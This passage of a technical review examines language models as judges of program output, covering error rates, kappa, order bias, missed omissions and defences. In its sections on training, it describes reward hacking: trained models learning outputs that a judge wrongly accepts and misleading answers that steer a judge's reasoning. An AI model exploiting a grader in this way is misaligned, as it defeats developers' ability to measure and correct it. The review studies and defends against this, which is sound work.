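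On the full set, where about one problem in ten needs a checker, the gains were 0.98 and 1.91 points. Version 5 has 279 problems and version 6 has 170, so each gain is worth about three problems. Zheng and colleagues sampled four answers per problem but don't report repeated training runs, and a difference this small could be partly chance. Scores rose on both versions, though. LiveCodeBench leaves out nearly all problems with more than one correct answer, so if the gain is real, the model learned something from the checked problems that also helped it with ordinary ones.

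## Language models as judges of equivalent output

A language model can judge output using only instructions in ordinary language, which helps when a requirement such as "a readable message that gives the average" is hard to write as code in a checker. The grader shows the outputs to the model and asks whether the candidate is acceptable. This method can allow for a reworded sentence without a dictionary of synonyms or a rule for each token, but the developer then has to find out how often the model is wrong.

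### From two outputs to a verdict

The grader runs the program as usual, captures the candidate output and puts it into a prompt. For the averaging exercise, the prompt might contain the exercise text, the input 56 81 86, the reference output and the candidate "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333", followed by a question and instructions on how to answer. The model replies in text, and ordinary code turns the reply into an accept or reject decision.

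Researchers have used language models to judge several kinds of output. Westenfelder and colleagues built a judge for Bash commands. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) uses one for questions about data returned by web services. *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) judges the results of database queries. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) judges the output of small neural networks, each trained for one text-processing function, such as extracting identifiers from links.

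| Judge | What it sees | What it decides | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westenfelder and colleagues | task, both commands, both outputs | whether the second command accomplishes the task | "true" or "false" |
| Kate and colleagues | reference and candidate only | whether they match, allowing paraphrase | "True" or "False" |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | reference and candidate tables only | which of six categories the result belongs to | a category, then a reason |
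| Deng and colleagues | specification, input, reference, candidate | whether the candidate applies the specification correctly | a reason, then a verdict |

Deng and colleagues' prompt is by far the strictest. It tells the judge to ignore differences in capitalization and quotation marks unless the specification makes them matter, but to reject missing items, changed values and a wrong order. If the specification asks for several identifiers without naming a format, the judge should accept either a bracketed list or separate lines. If the judge is unsure, it should reject the output. Many of these rules spell out in sentences what a contest site would set with flags.

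The order of the reply can matter too. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the reasons it gives can influence its verdict only if they come first.

The last step is reading the judge's verdict, and a mistake here can ruin the results. Deng and colleagues' judge ends with either "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT". A grader that searched the reply for "CORRECT" would find it in both and accept every output. The grader should read the verdict field and compare the whole word. It also needs a rule for replies that don't follow the format, such as "True, although the units differ". Counting these as rejections means rejecting some correct outputs, while dropping them from the score may remove the hardest cases.

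### Same meaning or task fulfilled

In the table's prompts, Kate and colleagues ask the judge whether the candidate means the same as the reference, while Westenfelder and colleagues ask whether the command does what the user wanted. The two answers usually, but not always, agree.

In the disk-usage example, the reference command, `du -s .`, prints 1024, and the model's command, `du -d 0 -h`, prints 1.0M. These outputs alone don't show which unit the 1024 is in. If it is in bytes, the two sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand. Westenfelder and colleagues describe it as bytes, although the usual Linux version of `du` counts in units of 1,024 bytes. A judge that made the same mistake and then compared the sizes would reject a correct output. A judge that also sees the commands is more likely to work out the units.

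If the user had asked for the size in kilobytes, as a plain number for another program to read, the same outputs would still mean the same thing, but 1.0M would no longer fulfil the task. Outputs with different meanings can also both be correct, as with the routes "1 2 3 6" and "1 4 5 6" in the route task. A judge that sees the map could accept the second route, but only by adding up the roads itself, which a checker does more reliably.

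The difference also matters when the reference is wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues tested their query system on BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions about databases with reference queries. Several questions about one database asked for an average total price, which the benchmark's own notes define as amount times price, but the reference queries averaged only one of the two. The system followed the definition, and the judge marked its answers wrong because they didn't match the reference results. After Bogdanov and colleagues corrected for such errors, the system's accuracy on that database rose from 65.6% to 71.9%.

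A judge that sees the task could in principle notice a faulty reference, but the evidence that it would is mixed. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that five leading models deferred to a flawed reference solution when marking multi-step derivations by an older model, GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5's working was clear and consistent. By contrast, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when experimenters swapped the reference for a different answer to a factual question, judges often ignored the new reference and relied on what they had learned in training, especially for well-known facts.

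Both results make sense if a judge overrules the reference only when it already knows the answer. A judge won't already know the average price in a particular database, for example, so for most program output it will probably follow the reference. Some developers want judges to do this. *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests judges that work from reference answers, uses a prompt instructing the model not to check the answer itself.

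### The Bash study

Westenfelder and colleagues tested their judge against several other ways of comparing commands. For each of 300 tasks, they had two different commands that accomplish it, which gave 300 equivalent pairs. To get non-equivalent pairs, they shifted the second column of commands by ten rows, so that each command was paired with one written for another task. A good method should accept all of the equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent ones.

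They report precision and recall, and the two error rates follow from these. If a method has recall R, it accepts 300 × R of the equivalent pairs, so its false rejection rate is 1 − R. If its precision is P, it also accepts 300 × R × (1 − P) ÷ P non-equivalent pairs. There are 300 of those in total, so:

false pass rate = R × (1 − P) ÷ P

With command outputs in the prompt, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.99. It therefore rejected 9% of the equivalent pairs and accepted 0.9% of the others (0.91 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99). That 0.9% is about three pairs, but it could be two to four because the published figures are rounded.

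| Method | Accuracy | Equivalent pairs rejected | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF on the outputs | 0.82 | 35% | 0.7% |
| Embeddings of the outputs | 0.90 | 17% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with outputs | 0.82 | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, with outputs | 0.80 | 40% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, with outputs | 0.95 | 9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4, commands only | 0.76 | 49% | close to 0% |

TF-IDF, which compares word frequencies, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, both have an accuracy of 0.82, but Llama accepts about 30 of the non-equivalent pairs and TF-IDF accepts only two. A small model can be a worse judge than a simple formula if the main concern is to keep wrong outputs from passing.

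All three language models did better when they saw the outputs. Without them, GPT-4 accepted only about half of the equivalent pairs and Llama only 5%, because the models had to predict what each command would print. This is hard because two commands with no words in common can print the same text, and changing one option can change the whole output. Models that judge longer programs have a similar problem. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models read functions without seeing their output, and 37% of the wrong approvals that the researchers analysed happened because the model missed faulty behaviour.

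Letting the judge run the program does not guarantee that it will. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) gave judges this ability when they assessed answers from generated simulators. A judge based on Claude Haiku ran the program in only 41.8% of its cases, and one based on Claude Sonnet did so in 11 of 50. They decided the rest from reading alone. It is safer for the grader to run the program every time and put the output in the judge's prompt.

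In the Bash study, GPT-4 reached 95% accuracy, five points more than the embedding model. However, GPT-4 saw the task, the commands and the outputs, while the embedding model saw only the outputs. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from the extra information and not from better judgement.

The larger problem is how Westenfelder and colleagues made the non-equivalent pairs. One of their tasks is to list the files in a folder that were last accessed over an hour ago. The correct command is `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`. A realistic mistake would be to write `-60` instead of `+60`, which would list the files accessed within the last hour. Both commands print file names from the same folder, so a judge would have to detect the changed sign or the wrong files in the list. In the study, the non-equivalent command paired with this one came from a task ten rows away, which might print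 the date or the status of a service, so a judge could reject the pair just by detecting that the outputs concern different things.

The 0.9% is therefore the false pass rate for outputs that answer a different question. Incorrect programs written for the right task usually print something much closer to the correct output, and the study does not report a rate for those. The false rejection rate of 9% is more informative because the equivalent pairs are real alternative solutions that people checked by hand.

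The judges were also old models. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and newer models would probably do better on the same pairs. Westenfelder and colleagues ran each judge with randomness set to the minimum, but they warn that verdicts can still vary and recommend several runs. They used embeddings instead of GPT-4 for their own ranking of models that write Bash commands.

### A judge more lenient than containment

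Kate and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, compared three criteria for judging the same answers. They wrote 1,298 questions about JSON responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. Fifteen models either answered each question directly or wrote a short Python program to extract the answer.

Kate and colleagues compared answers with references using three criteria. Their exact match ignored differences in capitalization, whitespace, duplicates, rounding and list order. The second criterion also accepted any answer that contained the reference. The third used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, which was given only the two strings. The judge was often the most lenient of the three, and they write that this metric "has a high false positive rate".

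They give no figure for that rate and report no comparison with human labels. The rate can't be worked out from the judge's extra acceptances either, because an accepted answer that doesn't contain the reference may be wrong, or it may be a correct paraphrase that the string comparisons missed. To tell how often each happens, someone would have to read a sample of the answers on which the criteria disagree, and a hundred would be enough for a rough estimate.

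There are still reasons to believe the remark. Some questions required a bare number, and models added a unit such as USD despite an instruction not to. The judge was not given the question, so it could not enforce that instruction. Other questions required lists, such as all hotels with free parking. A list with four of the five hotels looks very much like the right answer, and telling the judge that the match "does not need to be exact" does little to encourage a careful count.

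The study also found that models that answered directly often surrounded the answer with unwanted text. In one extreme case, the references averaged six characters and the model's answers averaged 1,044. When the same models wrote programs instead, the programs printed less besides the answer, so the gap between exact match and containment was smaller. A judge is therefore less useful when the output contains little besides the answer.

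Some judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge of legal answers with human raters. The judge wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all cases) and wrongly accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all cases). It tended to reject answers that were right but not specific enough, which the human raters accepted.

### Cohen's kappa and human labels

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of outputs as correct or wrong and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Deng and colleagues did this for 128 outputs, which they labelled themselves. Their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with them on 97.7%. The published error rates are enough to reconstruct the counts:

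| | Authors: correct | Authors: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 86 | 1 | 87 |
| Judge: wrong | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Total | 88 | 40 | 128 |

The percentage of agreement makes a judge look good even if it can't tell right from wrong. A judge that accepted everything would agree with these labels on 88 of 128 outputs, or 69%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

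Chance agreement is how often the judge and the authors would agree if each kept the same overall share of "correct" verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge's share is 87/128 and the authors' is 88/128, so both would say "correct" 46.7% of the time and "wrong" 10.0% of the time, for a total of 56.7%. Kappa is (0.9766 − 0.5674) ÷ (1 − 0.5674), or 0.946. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

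Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the judge. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) checked a GPT-4.1-mini judge on 50 answers, only seven of which people considered correct. The judge accepted one wrong answer and rejected one correct one. Agreement was 96%, almost as high as for Deng and colleagues, but kappa was only 0.834. Kappa was lower because a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with people on 43 of the 50.

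Looking at the two kinds of error separately is therefore more useful. The table's kappa for the database judge is calculated from Bogdanov and colleagues' published counts.

| Judge | Material | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | text functions | 1 of 40 | 2 of 88 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | text functions | 2 of 40 | 6 of 88 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | database results | 4 of 78 | 0 of 157 | 0.961 |
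| GPT-4.1-mini | web answers | 1 of 43 | 1 of 7 | 0.834 |

These judges look good, but the counts are small. One false pass in 40 wrong outputs is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 13%. For the false rejection rate, based on 88 correct outputs, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8%. The 128 labels are enough to show that GPT-5.5 agrees with the authors far more often than chance on this kind of output. They are too few to tell whether it passes one wrong output in 200 or one in ten, or whether its false pass rate differs from GPT-5.4-mini's, since the two models' false passes differ by a single output.

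Showing that a judge's false pass rate is below 1% takes many more labels. If the judge accepts none of n wrong outputs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3 ÷ n, so the judge would have to reject about 300 wrong outputs without a mistake. Correct outputs in the sample don't count toward the 300.

How people produce the labels also affects the result. Bogdanov and colleagues had two team members, one for each database, review the judge's verdicts and mark those they disagreed with. Someone who sees a verdict first is more likely to agree with it, so the judge may have made more errors than they marked. The judge also counted a result as correct if it contained the reference along with other values, so (42, 99) passed when the answer was 42. Under a stricter definition, some of the passes counted as right would be false passes.

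The labels are uncertain too. In the legal study, two raters who could see the official answers agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A judge that reached 0.95 against one of them wouldn't necessarily be better than the other rater, because it might only share the first rater's habits.

Measuring whether two models agree is easier than measuring whether they are correct, but it shows less. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers to factual questions. That suggests the choice between the two matters little, but both could still accept the same wrong answers.

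### Repeated runs and reversed order

Unlike exact matching, a model judge may give different verdicts on the same two texts, because language models normally generate text with some randomness. Most research on this inconsistency concerns preference, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Preference is harder to judge than equivalence because both answers may be good, so the reported figures probably overstate how inconsistent an equivalence judge would be.

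Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. Yagubyan had chosen close pairs, and the order of the answers varied between trials, so some of the minority verdicts may be due to order rather than chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran its judges three times on MT-Bench, a collection of answers to open-ended questions. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

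One remedy for inconsistent verdicts is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan found that an average of 11 runs were needed for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50 runs, but the number varied between pairs. About 30% of the pairs received the same verdict in every run, so one run was enough. For one judge, the verdicts on the least stable pair split 54% to 46%, and a vote of three runs on such a pair finds the majority verdict only 56% of the time. Voting therefore helps least when verdicts are least stable, and it does not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

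*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows that a judge can be very consistent without being accurate. The study tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, at their least random setting. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, its kappa was only 0.289. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias and a kappa of 0.875 on the same benchmark.

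The same study reports that agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and attributes the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because with three possible labels and a chance agreement of about one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the actual values of around 0.48. Much of the rest is probably due to the agreement figure leaving out pairs that people considered tied.

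Making a model's verdicts less random doesn't remove the effect of order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of a small Qwen model's pairwise verdicts at five levels of randomness. On the paper's harder questions, the instability score was between 0.378 and 0.379 at every level. A bias like this comes from the model, and repeated runs in the same order will reproduce it.

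A judge that decides whether a reference and a candidate output mean the same thing should give the same verdict whichever comes first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested a similar relation by asking models whether two mathematical sentences contradict each other. In about one case in ten, a model found a contradiction in one order but not in the other. A grader could ask in both orders and send any disagreements to a person. This check doesn't suit a judge that decides whether the task is fulfilled, because then the reference and the candidate have different roles.

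### Wording, numbers and long outputs

Small changes to a prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. The test used only ten questions and two judges, so that is about five changes, again on close pairs. It is still a reason to validate the exact prompt the grader will use, and to revalidate it after each edit.

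Different instructions have a more predictable effect. The *VerifyBench* prompt instructs the judge to ignore units and whether a number is approximate. A judge that followed it should accept the wrong answer "16.09 miles" in the exercise on converting 10 miles to kilometres. The prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allows for rounding to one decimal place and gives the example that 6.69 counts as 6.7. This rule is ambiguous for an average of 74.38 when the reference is 74.33. The two numbers differ when rounded to one decimal place (74.4 and 74.3), but a judge might also read the rule as permitting any difference of up to 0.1.

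Language models judge numbers well when the match must be exact. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with fixed rules on 70,431 answers to mathematics problems with whole-number solutions. The judge and the rules agreed on 99.31% of the answers, and in the 483 disagreements the judge was more lenient 351 times and stricter 132 times. *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge is not systematically lenient or strict. However, a split of almost three to one suggests some leniency, unless wrong answers were much more common than correct ones or the rules themselves were at fault.

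That test also covers only the answers that the rules could read. The rules found no final answer in another 24,641 runs, about a quarter of the total. A grader needs a judge for those runs, and the comparison can't show how well the judge handled them.

Judges have more trouble with equal numbers written in different forms. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a model compared answers from a mathematics tutoring program with those of another model and misjudged 6.3% of them. Some of the errors involved simple equivalents such as 2/4 and 0.5. The physics study also found that judges rejected answers that were correct within a tolerance, and that showing them the reference solution didn't help. A single reference number doesn't specify how much an answer may differ from it.

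One remedy is to write the permitted range into the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of factual questions, replaced a general instruction about significant figures with a range for each numeric answer, such as "anything between 103 and 107 km", and reports more robust grading. For the averaging exercise, the reference could state that any value from 74.325 to 74.335 is acceptable. The judge then only has to find the number and check that it lies in the range. Ordinary code can make that check without error, so the model is needed only to interpret the wording.

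Long outputs cost more to judge and may not fit into the prompt, so some graders truncate them. Bogdanov and colleagues show the judge only the first 500 characters of each table. They found that allowing 10,000 characters changed the overall accuracy by about 0.3%, probably because most answers in their benchmark are short. Truncation matters more for a program that prints a long list. If each line holds a four-digit number, 500 characters cover the first 100 lines, and a program whose first error is on line 101 passes.

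A judge may miss details even when it is shown the whole output. Kate and colleagues measured how well models find an answer in a long JSON response, though they didn't test models as judges. As the response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. The models also did better when the answer was near the end. A judge comparing two long outputs has to read both in the same way, and can easily miss a single wrong line in the middle.

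## False passes by model judges, in testing and in training

A model judge can miss a wrong line deep inside a long output, among other errors. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. A false pass in testing counts one wrong program as right, and a false pass in training also teaches the model being trained to produce more outputs like the one that passed.

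### Why a judge accepts wrong output

The table shows four wrong outputs and how each could pass. The first three are for the averaging exercise, where the correct answer is 74.33. The last is for the exercise on marks, which also required a bar chart.

| Wrong output | How a judge could come to accept it |
|---|---|
| The average of 3 numbers is 74.38 | It reads for the gist and overlooks one digit |
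| The average of 3 numbers is | It works out 74.33 from the task and overlooks that the program never printed it |
| Adding 56, 81 and 86 and dividing by 3 gives 74.38 | It takes a clear, correct description of the method as a sign of a correct result |
| Average = 33.33 (and no chart) | Everything on the page is right, and nothing points to what is missing |

*C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of reasoning and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, judge them. When the judge missed an alteration, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step", which suggests it was reading for the gist. It caught alterations more often in steps with concrete mathematics, such as fractions and sums, than in steps made up of connecting phrases. A wrong number should therefore be easier to catch than a wrong word, provided the judge compares the numbers.

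Missing text is harder to notice than wrong text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. On code changes, no model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 40%. Three of the models scored at least 86% when they looked for inserted lines in code changes instead. The best model scored 96% at finding numbers missing from sequences, which look more like program output. But scores tended to fall when fewer items were missing, and a nearly correct program may drop only one line of output.

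Those models date from early 2025, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in judges that check clinical notes against transcripts. They paired each flawed note with a sound version and counted how often the judge gave the flawed one a lower score. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when it had added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it had an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions.

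If a grader has a reference output, ordinary code can align the program's output with it and mark each missing line before the judge sees them. When Fu and colleagues marked the gaps in their documents with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

A judge may also fill a gap with what it already knows. *Judging Against the Reference* found that random swaps of the reference answer cut Llama 3.3 70B's judging accuracy on science questions from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5 never lost more than three points. Most of these errors were false rejections, but the same reliance on prior knowledge could produce a false pass if the judge supplies a number that the output lacks. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that newer models may be worse, since GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline when a text contradicted its knowledge, but it did not test judging.

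There is also evidence that wording can raise a score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) covers 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. In one of them, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on scores from another model that rated its reasoning step by step. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in its score disappeared, which means that much of the apparent improvement was in style.

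### How training changes an error rate

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem and all are wrong. If the judge rejects them all, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that answer earns 1 and the average is 1/8. Subtracting the average gives the accepted answer +7/8 and the other seven −1/8 each, before scaling, so everything the model learns from the problem comes from the judge's error.

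Rewarding one false pass does little harm if the judge made a random error, because the next error will favour some unrelated answer. But if the judge accepted the answer because of a property that the model can reproduce, the effects of these rewards add up across problems. The model may be rewarded for the same property on every problem, whereas it has to work out each correct solution afresh.

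An error rate measured on ordinary outputs may therefore not hold during training. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong output that has the property and rejects all other wrong outputs. If 1% of the model's wrong outputs have the property before training, a test at that point would show a false pass rate of 1%. If training raises the share to 60%, the false pass rate also rises to 60%, even though the judge is the same.

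### Rules, judges and classifiers on mathematical answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested graders on fixed data and in training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical datasets, generated two answers to each, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers that also included general science, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels (kappa = 0.93).

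They first tested three rule-based graders, programs that extract the final answer and compare it with the reference by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, whose answers took more varied forms.

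Huang and colleagues then added a model judge as a second stage to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. On one dataset, about three in ten of the answers that a small judge accepted at this stage were wrong. But the rules had already accepted most of the correct answers, so the precision of the two stages together stayed above 98%. Together they also recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone.

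In the training experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different graders and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The middle column gives the judge's results on the answers in the fixed data that the rules rejected.

| Grader that set the reward | Judge's precision and recall | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | | 41.0 |
| rules only | | 55.0 |
| rules, then a small general model | 0.68 and 0.49 | 57.3 |
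| rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 0.73 and 0.62 | 55.6 |

The general model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned judge was better on the fixed data by both measures, but it gained almost nothing over the rules. Near step 450, the reward from this judge jumped while the reward that GPT-4o would have given declined. The trained model had found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and the trained model's accuracy later collapsed. The table shows its best score, 55.6, rather than its final score.

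Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answer and tested judges with them on 471 problems. Judges that write out their reasoning often accepted these answers, in the worst case 77.9% of the time. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly like a classifier, accepted far fewer. Its larger version accepted at most 1.1% on any of six representative kinds. In a further training run with xVerify as the judge, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and training did not collapse.

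Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, whereas a classifier writes no reasoning to steer. Size can't explain the difference, because an xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters resisted misleading answers about as well as the larger one. Among judges that reason, larger models usually resisted better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 12.0% of misleading answers on average, against 1.2% for the general model of the same size. The comparison is limited because xVerify also had different training data and was used in only one training run.

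The small general model worked well as a judge in training, even though it accepted up to a quarter of some kinds of misleading answer in the test. Huang and colleagues think the model being trained was too weak to find such answers. A stable training run with one model is therefore poor evidence that the judge will reject misleading answers from a stronger one.

### From short answers to program output

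Judging the output of a program that prints one number is much like judging a mathematical answer, so Huang and colleagues' results probably apply best to such programs. Longer outputs leave more room for omissions, which a study of final answers hardly tests. But a programming task can prescribe the output format, and then rules reject fewer correct answers and a judge is less useful.

Running a program on several tests also reduces false passes if the judge's errors are independent. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong output 20% of the time, independently on each test. A program that is wrong on all five of its tests then passes with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if the judge accepts the output because of a property shared by everything the program prints, five tests are no better than one. Adding tests therefore gives little protection against a weakness in the judge that the model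 writing the programs has learned to exploit.

In one study from Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, Zhang trained a model to write programs and graded them with incomplete test suites, which let some wrong programs pass. The tests came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The missing tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems, and false passes didn't increase over 800 steps. This suggests that a model may not be able to exploit missing tests, but the study didn't use a model judge.

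### Random errors and exploitable ones

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. For random errors, a simple formula describes the effect. If a grader has a false rejection rate a and a false pass rate b, a correct answer earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The difference is the signal that the model learns from:

J = 1 − a − b

In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based grader had a = 10.4% and b = 0, so J was about 0.90. A model judge had a = 16.2% and b = 33.6%, so J was about 0.50. If all these errors were random, the model being trained would still learn from the judge, only more slowly.

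Training can still work when many rewards are randomly wrong. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, J is 0 and the model learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

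The effect of reward errors also depends on the training setup. Plesner and colleagues trained models on code and found that reversing up to 15% of the rewards, a whole group of answers at a time, lowered scores by less than two points. Reversing 10% of rewards individually lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues fixed the length of training and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, and saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. At the same J, false passes did more damage than false rejections. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

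Exploitable false passes can do far more harm, even when they are rare at first. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a grader for arithmetic tasks. Each fault made the grader accept any answer with a certain feature. With one fault, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. With another, it stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a third, which worked only half the time and so added too little reward. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the model already produced it by chance. Faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. In experiments by Li and colleagues with a model judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed.

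Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect grader good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these apparently conflicting claims by pointing out that Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, rather than reversing rewards at random. The errors therefore all pushed the model towards its existing mistakes.

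Researchers also disagree about why random rewards can improve a model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model. Others attribute the gain to a detail of the training method or to the strength of the model. There is also disagreement about what to aim for in a grader. Some researchers advise avoiding false passes above all, and others advise maximizing J, which counts both kinds of error equally. For a model judge with unknown weaknesses, avoiding false passes seems safer, because J doesn't measure whether a model will find them.

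The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics.

### Defences with measured results

The best-measured defence is to leave the judge as little as possible to decide. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which a language model uses simulated phone apps, for example to answer an email. Ordinary code checks the order and timing of actions and the details that must be exact, such as which email the model replied to. A judge compares only free text, such as the body of the message. The researchers tested both this verifier and a judge that received all the criteria in one prompt on 450 hand-labelled runs.

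| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Code and judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 310 runs were wrong. The judge alone accepted roughly 100 of them, and the combined verifier accepted about one. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, so the gain came from dividing up the work. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the combined verifier left precision at 0.98.

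Program output is untrusted text that can mislead a judge. Froger and colleagues found that a model in training learned to get uninformative messages past their first verifier. They then added a general check on the style of the text, which stopped the problem in their follow-up experiments.

Splitting a judge's question into smaller ones also helps. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. This method is still a weak detector, but a grader for program output can take its list from the reference.

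*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to compare predicted and actual terminal output from machine-learning programs. The judge has to quote the main result line from each text before giving a verdict, and then apply a fixed limit to the difference. The limit for successful runs is 15%, which suits rough predictions but would let 74.38 pass for 74.33. The quotations are useful whatever the limit, because code can check that both lines occur in the outputs.

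A developer can also test a grader before training by giving it outputs with known faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this with ordinary grading programs, some of them deliberately faulty. One mathematics grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and tightening a loose numeric tolerance removed the rest. Ray then ran an optimiser that chose among fixed answer templates. With the faulty grader, it reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict grader, both figures were 91%. The tasks were artificial, and the optimiser was much simpler than a language model.

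The same test works for a model judge. In the averaging exercise, a developer could change one digit in each correct output, delete a line or swap two numbers, and count how many of the results pass. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier on altered runs. They warn that such tests catch only the faults their designers expect, and that altered runs may not resemble real ones. Training the judge on known failures has the same limit. Li and colleagues used such training to cut the average number of false passes in a training run from 655 to 42, which prevented the collapses. A fresh search still found answers that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

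People therefore still need to read some of the outputs that pass. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) used a judge only where fixed rules had failed, and a manual check of 100 of its verdicts found over 95% agreement. But the error rate among passes can be higher than the overall error rate. If a judge accepted 40 of 100 outputs, and its only errors were four false passes, agreement would be 96% but one pass in ten would be wrong. Checking only accepted outputs gives a better estimate of how many passes are wrong, for the same effort.

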